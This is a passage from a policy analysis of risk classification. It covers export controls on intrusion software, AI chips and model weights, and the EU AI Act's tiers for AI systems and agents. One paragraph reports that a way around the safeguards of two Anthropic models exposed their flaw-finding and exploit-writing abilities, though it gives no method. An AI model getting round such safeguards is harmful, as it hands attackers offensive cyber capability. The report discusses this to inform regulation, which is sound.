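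None of these commentators names a dangerous program that the entry missed. The case is good evidence of how a narrow description creates a gap, but not of how much harm the gap did.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar members had already made the opposite mistake. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the group of 41 states agreed in December 2013 to add cybersecurity items to its control lists. One concern was that companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. But the new entries relied on a broad term, "intrusion software", instead of naming spyware products.

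Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Broad New Licensing Requirements for Exports Involving Cybersecurity Technology* (2015) describes "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. To meet the definition, the software also had to extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path to run instructions supplied from outside.

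The members controlled the products and knowledge behind intrusion software rather than the software itself, since controlling the software could have made it a crime to carry an infected laptop abroad. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the American proposal, covered systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It also covered software for developing those items, and technology for developing intrusion software. According to Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, companies would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with few exceptions.

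Defenders do many of the things in the definition. A bank may hire a security firm to break into its network and show what a criminal could do. The firm's testers try to avoid the bank's monitoring and run their own code on its computers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may write code that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real. Sending the company an explanation of how the code works could count as exporting technology, and so could explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office. The researcher might then have to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed open to attackers.

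Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the wording was "overbroad, vague" and would harm American researchers and cyber-defence companies. He thought BIS's published answers to common questions fixed neither problem, and he expected the wording to affect his own research directly. Steptoe warned that the burden on companies could be prohibitive.

These were predictions, often from people with work or clients at stake, and BIS never put the 2015 proposal into force. But the government took the objections seriously enough to reopen the international agreement. In December 2017, the Wassenaar members narrowed the wording from "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it to "command and control", which is closer to what an attacker does with infected computers. They also exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to a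 cyber incident, and software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission.

BIS published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule includes a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which allows most exports to most countries but is stricter for some government buyers. An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the system owner's authorisation.

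The 2013 definition classified tools by what they do, so a spyware company couldn't escape controls by renaming its product. But it also made no distinction between attackers and security professionals who use the same techniques with permission. The later revision reintroduced purpose and consent as criteria. An AI agent that finds and exploits software flaws would raise the same difficulty, because its capability is the same whether it works for the system's owner or for an attacker.

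A narrow example can also lead to a broad rule. The drafters probably had a fairly specific product in mind, but their description of what spyware does also fitted many tools that they did not want to control.

### Chips just below the line

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of chips that met two numerical thresholds at once. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The second was an interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

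Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with versions for the Chinese market:

| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Restricted in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

According to CSET, Nvidia designed its chips for China around interconnect speed. It reduced that speed and left the processing scores unchanged. The H800's processing score was more than three times the threshold, but the controls didn't cover it because a chip had to meet both the processing and interconnect conditions. CSIS (2025), a think tank in Washington, counts Nvidia's continued supply of slightly weaker chips among the reasons the controls fell short of their goals.

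Classifying by resemblance would have worked better here, because anyone who compared an A800 with an A100 would have put them in the same class. The rule separated them because it checked only two numbers, one of which Nvidia could change with acceptable drawbacks.

A year later, BIS (2023) revised the thresholds. It dropped the interconnect threshold and called the processing score "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip now falls in the strictest category if it has either a TPP of at least 4,800, or both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

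BIS added a density threshold to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as Export Compliance Daily reports. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 have the same total as one chip at the threshold of 4,800. If each measures 250 square millimetres, its density is 6.4 and the rule covers it. A designer could spread the same performance over 600 square millimetres, for a density of about 2.7, which the rule does not cover. The workaround is therefore still possible, but it is expensive because each chip would need 2.4 times as much silicon.

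BIS also began requiring notice of exports of certain chips just below the restricted threshold. This is sensible because companies can design chips to fall below the threshold, and with notice, officials at least learn who is buying them.

The revised rule controls some gaming chips and excludes others. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside the entry if its TPP is below 4,800, but not if its TPP is higher. This is why CSET reports that the rule controls high-performing gaming chips, while Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reports that it excludes certain high-end ones. Some chips that people buy to play games face export controls, an over-classification that BIS accepted to close the gap. Below 4,800, a chip's marketing can decide whether the entry covers it, much as intended purpose does under the EU's AI Act.

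Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 were below the 2023 limits. In April 2025, the government stopped relying on those limits and told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China.

Nobody misread an example in any of this. Nvidia's engineers understood the thresholds very well and built chips to fit them.

### A control on AI models

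In January 2025, BIS extended its list to the weights of certain advanced AI models through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who has them can run the model. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, the entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The EU's AI Act also uses a training-compute threshold for some duties.

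This entry named no product or use, so readers could not misjudge its scope by thinking of a familiar chatbot. But training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A developer with a more efficient method could reach the same capability with fewer operations. A smaller model trained mainly to attack computer networks could fall below the threshold, while a large model that mostly writes marketing copy could exceed it. The entry excluded open-weight models however capable they were, which makes some sense because a licence can do little to control a file that anyone can download.

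The rule was never really tested, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Critics in industry and allied governments had also objected to much more than the entry on model weights. The rule's withdrawal is therefore poor evidence on whether a compute threshold classifies models correctly.

A year later, the government used a catch-all instead. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a licence before any foreign national could access two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards. This workaround gave access to the models' full cybersecurity capabilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit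 them. The concern seems to have been about capability, because the models' advertised uses had not changed.

The letter was a fast but very imprecise control, aimed at foreign spies but also cutting off American users such as accountants. The Commerce Department relied partly on a catch-all for military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

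Reddie (2026) describes a second letter dated 26 June that allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. A user of an online model sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

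The government could argue that remote users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats this as a serious argument but one that is hard to reconcile with the rules on object code. Giving object code to a foreign colleague in the United States does not count as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

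Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that worry it and publish them as a temporary entry, in the same holding class as the 2020 imaging software. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. But BIS would still face the old problem of how broadly to draft the entry. A close description of Mythos 5 might not cover the next dangerous model, while a description of every model that can find software flaws would also cover the tools that defenders use.

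### The position in late 2026

At the end of 2026, the list has no entry for model weights. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule. It focuses instead on rented computing power. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries, without importing them.

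Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to significant computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Chips for companies with American headquarters can be exempt from this requirement.

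BIS seems to have learned from the earlier workarounds. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between several buildings, because linked data centres count together. A change of use after the export can also require a licence. For example, a data centre that starts by serving local hospitals would need one if it later rented most of its chips to a Chinese AI company, even though the chips hadn't moved.

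The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, which BIS gives as examples. Without the exemption, a Chinese shop might need American permission to rent enough computing power to recommend products to its customers. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train other AI models, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which they are doing. Whether the exemption leads to under-classification will depend on how closely exporters and BIS check the actual use. The rule is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet.

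### Telling the causes apart

One way to identify the cause of a misplacement is to ask what would have corrected it:

| Case | Cause | Main error | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging software, 2020 | An entry written around one kind of program | Under-classification of similar software | Describe the function, or add programs that achieve it differently |
| Intrusion software, 2013 and 2015 | Wording too wide | Over-classification of defensive work | Add exceptions for purpose and consent |
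| AI chips, 2022 | A number that a designer could avoid | Under-classification of near-identical chips | Measure something that is more expensive to change |

Better examples would not have kept the A800 off the market, because it complied with the rule as written. They might have helped with intrusion software if the drafters had tested their definition on a bank's security contractor as well as on a spyware company. But that definition covered too much, while the suspected problem with AI agents is that familiar examples make the top tier too small.

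Only the imaging software comes close to fitting that suspicion, and only in part. Its narrow description was the rule itself, so an exporter who classified a slightly different program as EAR99 was applying the law correctly. In a scheme for AI agents that has a general rule and a few commercial examples, a reader who treated the examples as the limits of the rule would be making a mistake. The 2020 entry is evidence that drafters who work from one product can leave similar dangerous products in the lowest class, but not that readers narrow a broad rule to fit its examples.

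The distinction also matters to auditors of agent tiers. If a scheme puts agents that can spend more than $1,000 without approval in the top tier, an auditor might find a purchasing agent in the middle tier with a limit of $999 per payment and no limit on the number of payments. Its owner may have read every example correctly and set the limit to stay below the threshold, as Nvidia did when it chose 400 gigabytes per second.

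## Earlier AI risk tiers: lists of uses and general-purpose models

The European Union's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, identified high-risk systems mainly by their use. The final law, in 2024, kept that approach and added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, with a threshold for the largest. American export officials had made a similar change, from descriptions of particular products to numerical thresholds. Many AI agents run on general-purpose models, but an agent's own risk tier still depends largely on what its provider says it is for.

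### Levels and scores before the AI Act

Germany's federal government set up its Data Ethics Commission in July 2018, according to BfDI, the country's data protection authority. In its 2019 opinion, the commission proposed five levels for algorithmic systems, based on how likely and how severe the harm from a system would be. Level 1 covers applications with little or no potential for harm and carries no special duties. At Level 2, an operator might have to publish a risk assessment. Level 3 could require a licence, and Level 4 could require a live connection that lets a regulator monitor the system at all times. Level 5 means a full or partial ban.

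The Data Ethics Commission based these levels on criteria rather than a list of uses. It wanted assessors to consider how many people a system affects, its part in a decision, whether anyone can reverse the effects, and the operator's market power. It also distinguished three kinds of decision: those humans make using an algorithm's calculations, those humans make but an algorithm largely dictates, and those that take effect with no human involved. An agent with company credentials could reach a high level on these criteria whatever its maker called it. But the Commission only outlined the criteria and left lawmakers to write the scheme for turning them into a level.

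The German digital trade association Bitkom worried about over-classification. In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2020), it complained that the Data Ethics Commission's opinion attributed a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine, and it warned of bureaucracy that would help nobody. A drinks machine would presumably belong in Level 1, so its maker would face no special duties, but someone would still have to classify it.

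Canada's rules for automated decisions by government, which use a scored questionnaire, took effect in April 2019, and officials have since revised the questions and the scoring, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). An early version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. The current one, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

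The risk questions carry up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of the maximum is at Level I, up to 50% is Level II, and up to 75% is Level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for risk-reducing measures can take 15% off the system's risk score. For example, the deduction would lower a score of 95 points (56%) to about 81 (48%), moving the system from Level III to Level II. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level II system can make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Level III.

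Because the tool adds up points, low scores can offset high ones, which ARC's highest-dimension rule prevents. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 points, about 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no other points would be at Level II. That is an extreme case, since a system with such serious effects would normally also get points for its data and algorithm.

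The tool can also rate a system too low when the assessor lacks information. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. The questions about data carry 55 points, almost a third of the total, so a department that knew little about a system's data could place it a level or more too low even if it read every question correctly. The instructions partly make up for this by calling for a second assessment before launch and an update whenever the system's functions or scope change.

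The directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. An agent that manages a department's servers makes no such decisions, so it does not have to go through the questionnaire, however much damage it could do.

In February 2022, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a broader framework that describes an AI system in its context along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output (OECD, 2022). Its criteria include the industrial sector, the breadth of deployment and whether the system affects critical functions. The framework can inform a risk assessment but does not assign a tier itself. To show how much AI systems differ, the OECD compares virtual assistants, self-driving vehicles and video recommendations for children.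 The virtual assistant example is already dated, because a product sold under that name today may send emails and pay bills.

| Scheme | What it covers | What it sorts by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Commission, 2019 | Algorithmic systems in general | Likelihood and severity of harm | Five levels |
| Canada, from 2019 | Government decisions about clients | Points from a questionnaire | Four levels |
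| European Commission, 2021 | AI systems on the EU market | Mainly intended purpose | Prohibited, high-risk, and low or minimal risk |
| OECD, 2022 | AI systems in specific contexts | Five descriptive dimensions | A profile, with no tier |

### The 2021 list of uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) classified two kinds of AI systems as high-risk. The first was safety components of products that already needed a third-party check, such as some machinery and medical devices. The second was stand-alone systems for uses in the eight areas of Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

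The European Commission borrowed its emphasis on intended purpose from product safety law. That approach suits products with one main use, such as hip implants. It also suits software for ranking job applicants, because the company that sells it can find "employment" on the list of uses and know which risk tier applies.

The European Commission deliberately kept Annex III short, including only systems whose risks had "already materialised" or were likely to do so in the near future. This spared companies the cost of complying with rules against speculative dangers, but it also tied the list to the products and scandals of the time. Critical infrastructure is the main exception, but most of the eight areas concern decisions about individuals, like those made by the hiring screener and the credit scorer in the worked case on exemplar models.

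The proposal let the European Commission add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas already listed. The Commission could have added a new kind of hiring tool fairly easily. It would have been much harder to add an agent that is dangerous because it can take over an ordinary company's computers, since none of the eight areas describes that danger.

### Models with no single use

By the time of the proposal, OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, a language model that could write adverts, answer questions and summarise documents. Suppose one customer uses such a model to write adverts and another uses it to rank job applicants. The second customer's system clearly matches Annex III, but the model itself is much harder to place in a tier.

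If a model counts as high-risk whenever it could be put to a high-risk use, every capable language model is high-risk, including one used only to write adverts. If only the stated purpose matters, a model sold for "generating text" is never high-risk, and the duties fall on the customer who uses it to build a hiring tool. That customer did not train the model and may not be able to find out what data went into it.

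Lawmakers tried versions of both answers. In late 2021, after 18 member states had sent written comments, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2021) drafted a first partial compromise. Under that draft, a general-purpose system would not fall under the regulation just because it was put on the market. Anyone who gave it a regulated purpose would become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

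By December 2022, the Council had moved to an agreed position that would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people could use for high-risk purposes. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 instead placed duties directly on "foundation models", which developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks. These duties applied whether or not a model's use was on the list. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the finished law, notes that the initial draft did not include general-purpose models and links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, shortly before the Council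 settled its position. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which European Parliament Research counts among the changes the Council and Parliament made to the proposal.

### The second track

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computational operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

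Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) describe general-purpose models with "systemic risk" as an "even more targeted category" in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. A model belongs to this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*).

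Engineers often estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold.

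Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The threshold initially limited these duties to very few companies. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros and said that "a handful of companies" developed such models.

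Training compute is no better a measure of capability here than in the American export rule on model weights, whose threshold was ten times higher. But the EU's threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can also place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) start with the size of the model and its training data, but also include its autonomy and the tools it can access. A small model that is unusually good at breaking into networks could therefore qualify if officials noticed it.

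The threshold could also over-classify models as time passes. The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, while the threshold stays fixed unless the European Commission adjusts it. An ordinary model could eventually exceed it without being near the frontier. According to the Act's recitals, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. As of July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵.

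### What the list still decides

The second track classifies only models, so the older rules still apply to the systems built on them. As adopted, the European Union's *Annex III* still lists uses by area, such as biometrics. A hiring tool with no access to other software is therefore normally high-risk, while an agent with wide access to a company's cloud account usually is not, even if both run on the same model.

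| System | Duties on the model's provider | Tier of the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool on a systemic-risk model | Basic and extra duties | High-risk |
| Cloud agent on the same model | Basic and extra duties | Usually no match in Annex III |
| Hiring tool on a small, specialised model | None under this track | High-risk |
| Cloud agent on a smaller general-purpose model | Usually basic duties only | Usually no match in Annex III |

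The duties on large models still protect people who use the cloud agent. If the model's provider finds during testing that the model can write working attack code, it can add safeguards that carry over to every agent built on the model. But the provider cannot know which credentials each customer will later give the agent. The company that builds the agent does know, but it normally has no duties as a model provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and adding a terminal and a password takes almost no compute.

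The Act covers changes of use. A company that repurposes a general assistant to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system. Annex III has no similar trigger for a company that gives the assistant permission to delete databases while its stated purpose stays the same.

Even the stated purpose can be unclear. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups, questions the assumption that every AI system has one intended purpose. It notes that shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. A product that offers both settings does not clearly belong in a single tier.

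### Forecasts and counts

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two later studies reported larger shares. Each came from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes business use of AI, or its non-profit institute.

The earlier study, appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), applied the draft rules to 106 systems from a public library of business uses. It classified 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and one system as possibly prohibited. The other 40% were unclear, so the high-risk share could be from 18% to 58%. That 40-point range is much larger than the gap between 18% and the top of the forecast.

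Some of the doubt came from undefined terms. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether software that predicts when a machine will break down counted as a "safety component", since it is often separate from the machine. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk tier when in doubt, but its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could belong in the lower tier. If both are right, many of these systems would be placed in a higher tier than necessary.

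In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the risk tier depends heavily on business function. Nine of the ten human resources systems are high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales. A chatbot for job candidates is high-risk, for example, while wind power forecasting is low-risk. The database comes mostly from industry and leans towards Germany and the EU. It also predates the exemption in Article 6(3), which removes some systems with uses listed in Annex III from the high-risk tier.

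The 2026 study covers 628 German start-ups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe could not classify 69 of them, often because their websites left out relevant details. Of the other 559, it classified 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as subject to transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk. The high-risk share of the full sample would be 23% if none of the 69 unclassified firms were high-risk and 34% if all of them were.

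The institute concludes that the European Commission's forecast does not apply to German AI start-ups. But the forecast was about applications, while the institute classified each firm by its riskiest use, so a firm with one high-risk product and five harmless ones counts as high-risk.

Counting firms instead of uses makes a large difference because the institute found 2,451 uses, or about 3.9 per firm. If 5% of uses were high-risk and spread randomly among firms with 3.9 uses each, about 18% of firms would have at least one (1 − 0.95³·⁹). If 15% were high-risk, about 47% of firms would. The figure of 25.4% would require only about 7% of uses to be high-risk. But a firm that sells one hiring tool may well sell another, so high-risk uses are probably concentrated in fewer firms, and their true share is probably above 7%. That share could be within the forecast of 5% to 15% or above it. The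 institute labelled each use separately, so it should be possible to count high-risk uses directly, which would test the forecast much better.

The 25.4% may also be too high because the institute ignored the exemptions in Article 6(3). The start-ups are also not a random sample of AI applications, since AI is at the core of their business and many work in health or transport, where high-risk uses are common.

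The study's own classification errors mostly placed firms in too high a tier. The institute had five language models vote on the tier of each use, then had two experts check the results. The experts disagreed with the models about 58 of the 559 firms, of which the models had placed 57 too high and one too low. Without the corrections, 197 firms, or 35%, would have been in the high-risk tier. However, the experts saw the models' answers before giving their own, which may have made them less likely to spot other mistakes.

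Wrongly treating a product as high-risk could cost a typical start-up roughly a tenth to a fifth of the money it has raised. The institute cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one high-risk product comply. Median funding in the study was between €1.4 million and €2.4 million, depending on the tier.

If the high-risk share turned out to be well above the forecast, it would mean that the law covers more systems than officials expected, possibly including some harmless ones. It would not be evidence that anyone had under-classified a system. Neither study compared providers' own classifications with independent ones or looked for dangerous systems that the law leaves in a low tier. The rules for Annex III uses do not apply until December 2027, so many providers have not yet had to commit to a tier.

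In the 2026 study, 13% of generative AI start-ups were high-risk, compared with 29% of the others. Perhaps most of them sell harmless writing tools, or perhaps a list of uses from 2021 misses some of what their products can do. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. For each use, the institute's software collected eight details, including the purpose, the sector and the level of autonomy, but not the tools, accounts or credentials available to the system. A start-up whose agent has administrator access to its customers' servers could be among the 270 in the low-risk tier.

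## The European Commission's 2026 examples of high-risk systems

The AI Act leaves providers to decide whether their systems match Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. Article 6(5) requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The deadline was 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May.

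The Commission extended the deadline for consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach, so a provider that departs from an example will probably need a good reason.

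The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. Only one of the standards had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

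A high-risk system already on sale before a cut-off date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore launch a simple hiring tool before the cut-off and add functions in small updates. Whether each update counts as a significant change could matter a great deal, as it did for medical devices that gradually diverged from their predicates.

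### The test in order

A provider first establishes the system's intended purpose. Paragraph 10 of the European Commission's draft excludes foreseeable misuse from that purpose, so a coding agent's risk class does not depend on whether a criminal could use it for hacking.

The provider then looks for a match in Annex III. An agent that ranks job applicants matches whether a recruiter checks every ranking or none. The European Commission says in paragraph 70 that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". It reasons that human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems and does not change what a system is for. Providers therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding an "approve" button. But removing the button from a system outside Annex III does not make it high-risk, whereas in ARC, full autonomy is enough to put a system in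 the top tier.

A system that matches Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The Commission's explanations of the conditions include these contrasts:

| Exemption | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
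| Improving finished human work | Polishing the wording of a manager's completed promotion report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, and nobody separately assesses whether it is dangerous. The Commission accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risk. Human involvement can matter at this stage only as evidence that the system's task is as limited as the provider claims.

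A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance, health or behaviour. For example, software that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions could normally be exempt. But if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

Under paragraph 75, the Commission also treats several systems as one high-risk system when their linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". For example, one agent might collect CVs, another extract each applicant's skills and another score the results. The first two might qualify as preparatory if they worked alone, but together all three are high-risk. This rule avoids the weakness of split predicates in device law. However, it covers only combinations with a purpose in Annex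 III, and an email-reading agent linked to one that pays invoices has no such purpose.

Paragraph 90 could make this rule much broader. Read literally, it denies the exemptions to any system that is part of an "agentic" system, even one that only removes duplicate files. Paragraph 76 keeps the exemptions for procedural functions that are genuinely separate and do not influence individual decisions. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, so the Commission probably meant paragraph 75 and its condition about a high-risk purpose. Until the Commission corrects the reference, a cautious provider might classify a harmless component as high-risk.

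A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept this requirement in July 2026 but simplified the form. National authorities can review the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. However, a provider that finds no match in Annex III is not claiming an exemption, so it does not have to register its system. The database will therefore list an exempt tool that schedules job interviews, but not an agent with administrator access to a company's servers.

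### A general agent sold for software work

Suppose a company sells an agent that can browse the web, run commands in a terminal and log in to a customer's cloud account. The company's documents all describe the agent as a tool for writing, testing and releasing code, and clearly exclude the uses in Annex III. Annex III does not list software development, so the agent is not high-risk, whatever its permissions.

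The agent could become high-risk if the company adds a page that shows managers how much working code each developer produces with it. Annex III covers systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance, so the agent would then match the list, and it would probably count as profiling too. The European Commission says in paragraph 278 that a system showing performance data only to the worker should not be high-risk. The agent's class can therefore depend on who is allowed to see the page, but not on what the agent is allowed to delete.

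Broad marketing can also make the agent high-risk. Suppose the company starts advertising it for "any job you do at a computer" and drops the exclusions. Under paragraph 12, the European Commission would treat the agent's purpose as including high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, especially if the agent is capable of them and customers are likely to try them. To undo this, the company would need to limit the agent's uses clearly in all its materials, not just in its terms of service.

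If the company ruled out using the agent to rank applicants, the agent would leave the high-risk class but keep its terminal and credentials. Its classification would have depended on that possible use, not on its power over the cloud account.

The same rule could also put much weaker products in too high a risk tier. A chatbot with no tools can still rank CVs that someone pastes into it. If its maker advertises it for all uses without exclusions, it is high-risk under paragraph 12, while the carefully marketed agent with cloud credentials is not.

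### When infrastructure makes the agent high-risk

Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission reads this much more narrowly than the wording might suggest, so the category does not cover every agent that runs a power company's computers.

First, the organisation using the agent must be one that an EU country has formally identified as critical. This status can be confidential, so the provider may not know whether a customer has it. The Commission answers that providers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical organisations can demand this when buying a system, without explaining why. Even so, the same software could be high-risk for one electricity company and not for another.

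The agent must also perform a safety function, which means directly protecting the infrastructure from physical harm. An agent that shuts down equipment when a dangerous fault occurs would qualify, but tools that forecast demand, improve efficiency or are used only for cybersecurity would not. Cloud services and data centres can count as critical digital infrastructure, but the Commission's only high-risk example for that sector is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

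This approach classifies an agent by what it is meant to protect rather than what it could break. An agent that can reconfigure every server at a large cloud provider would fall outside the class if its job were to reduce costs.

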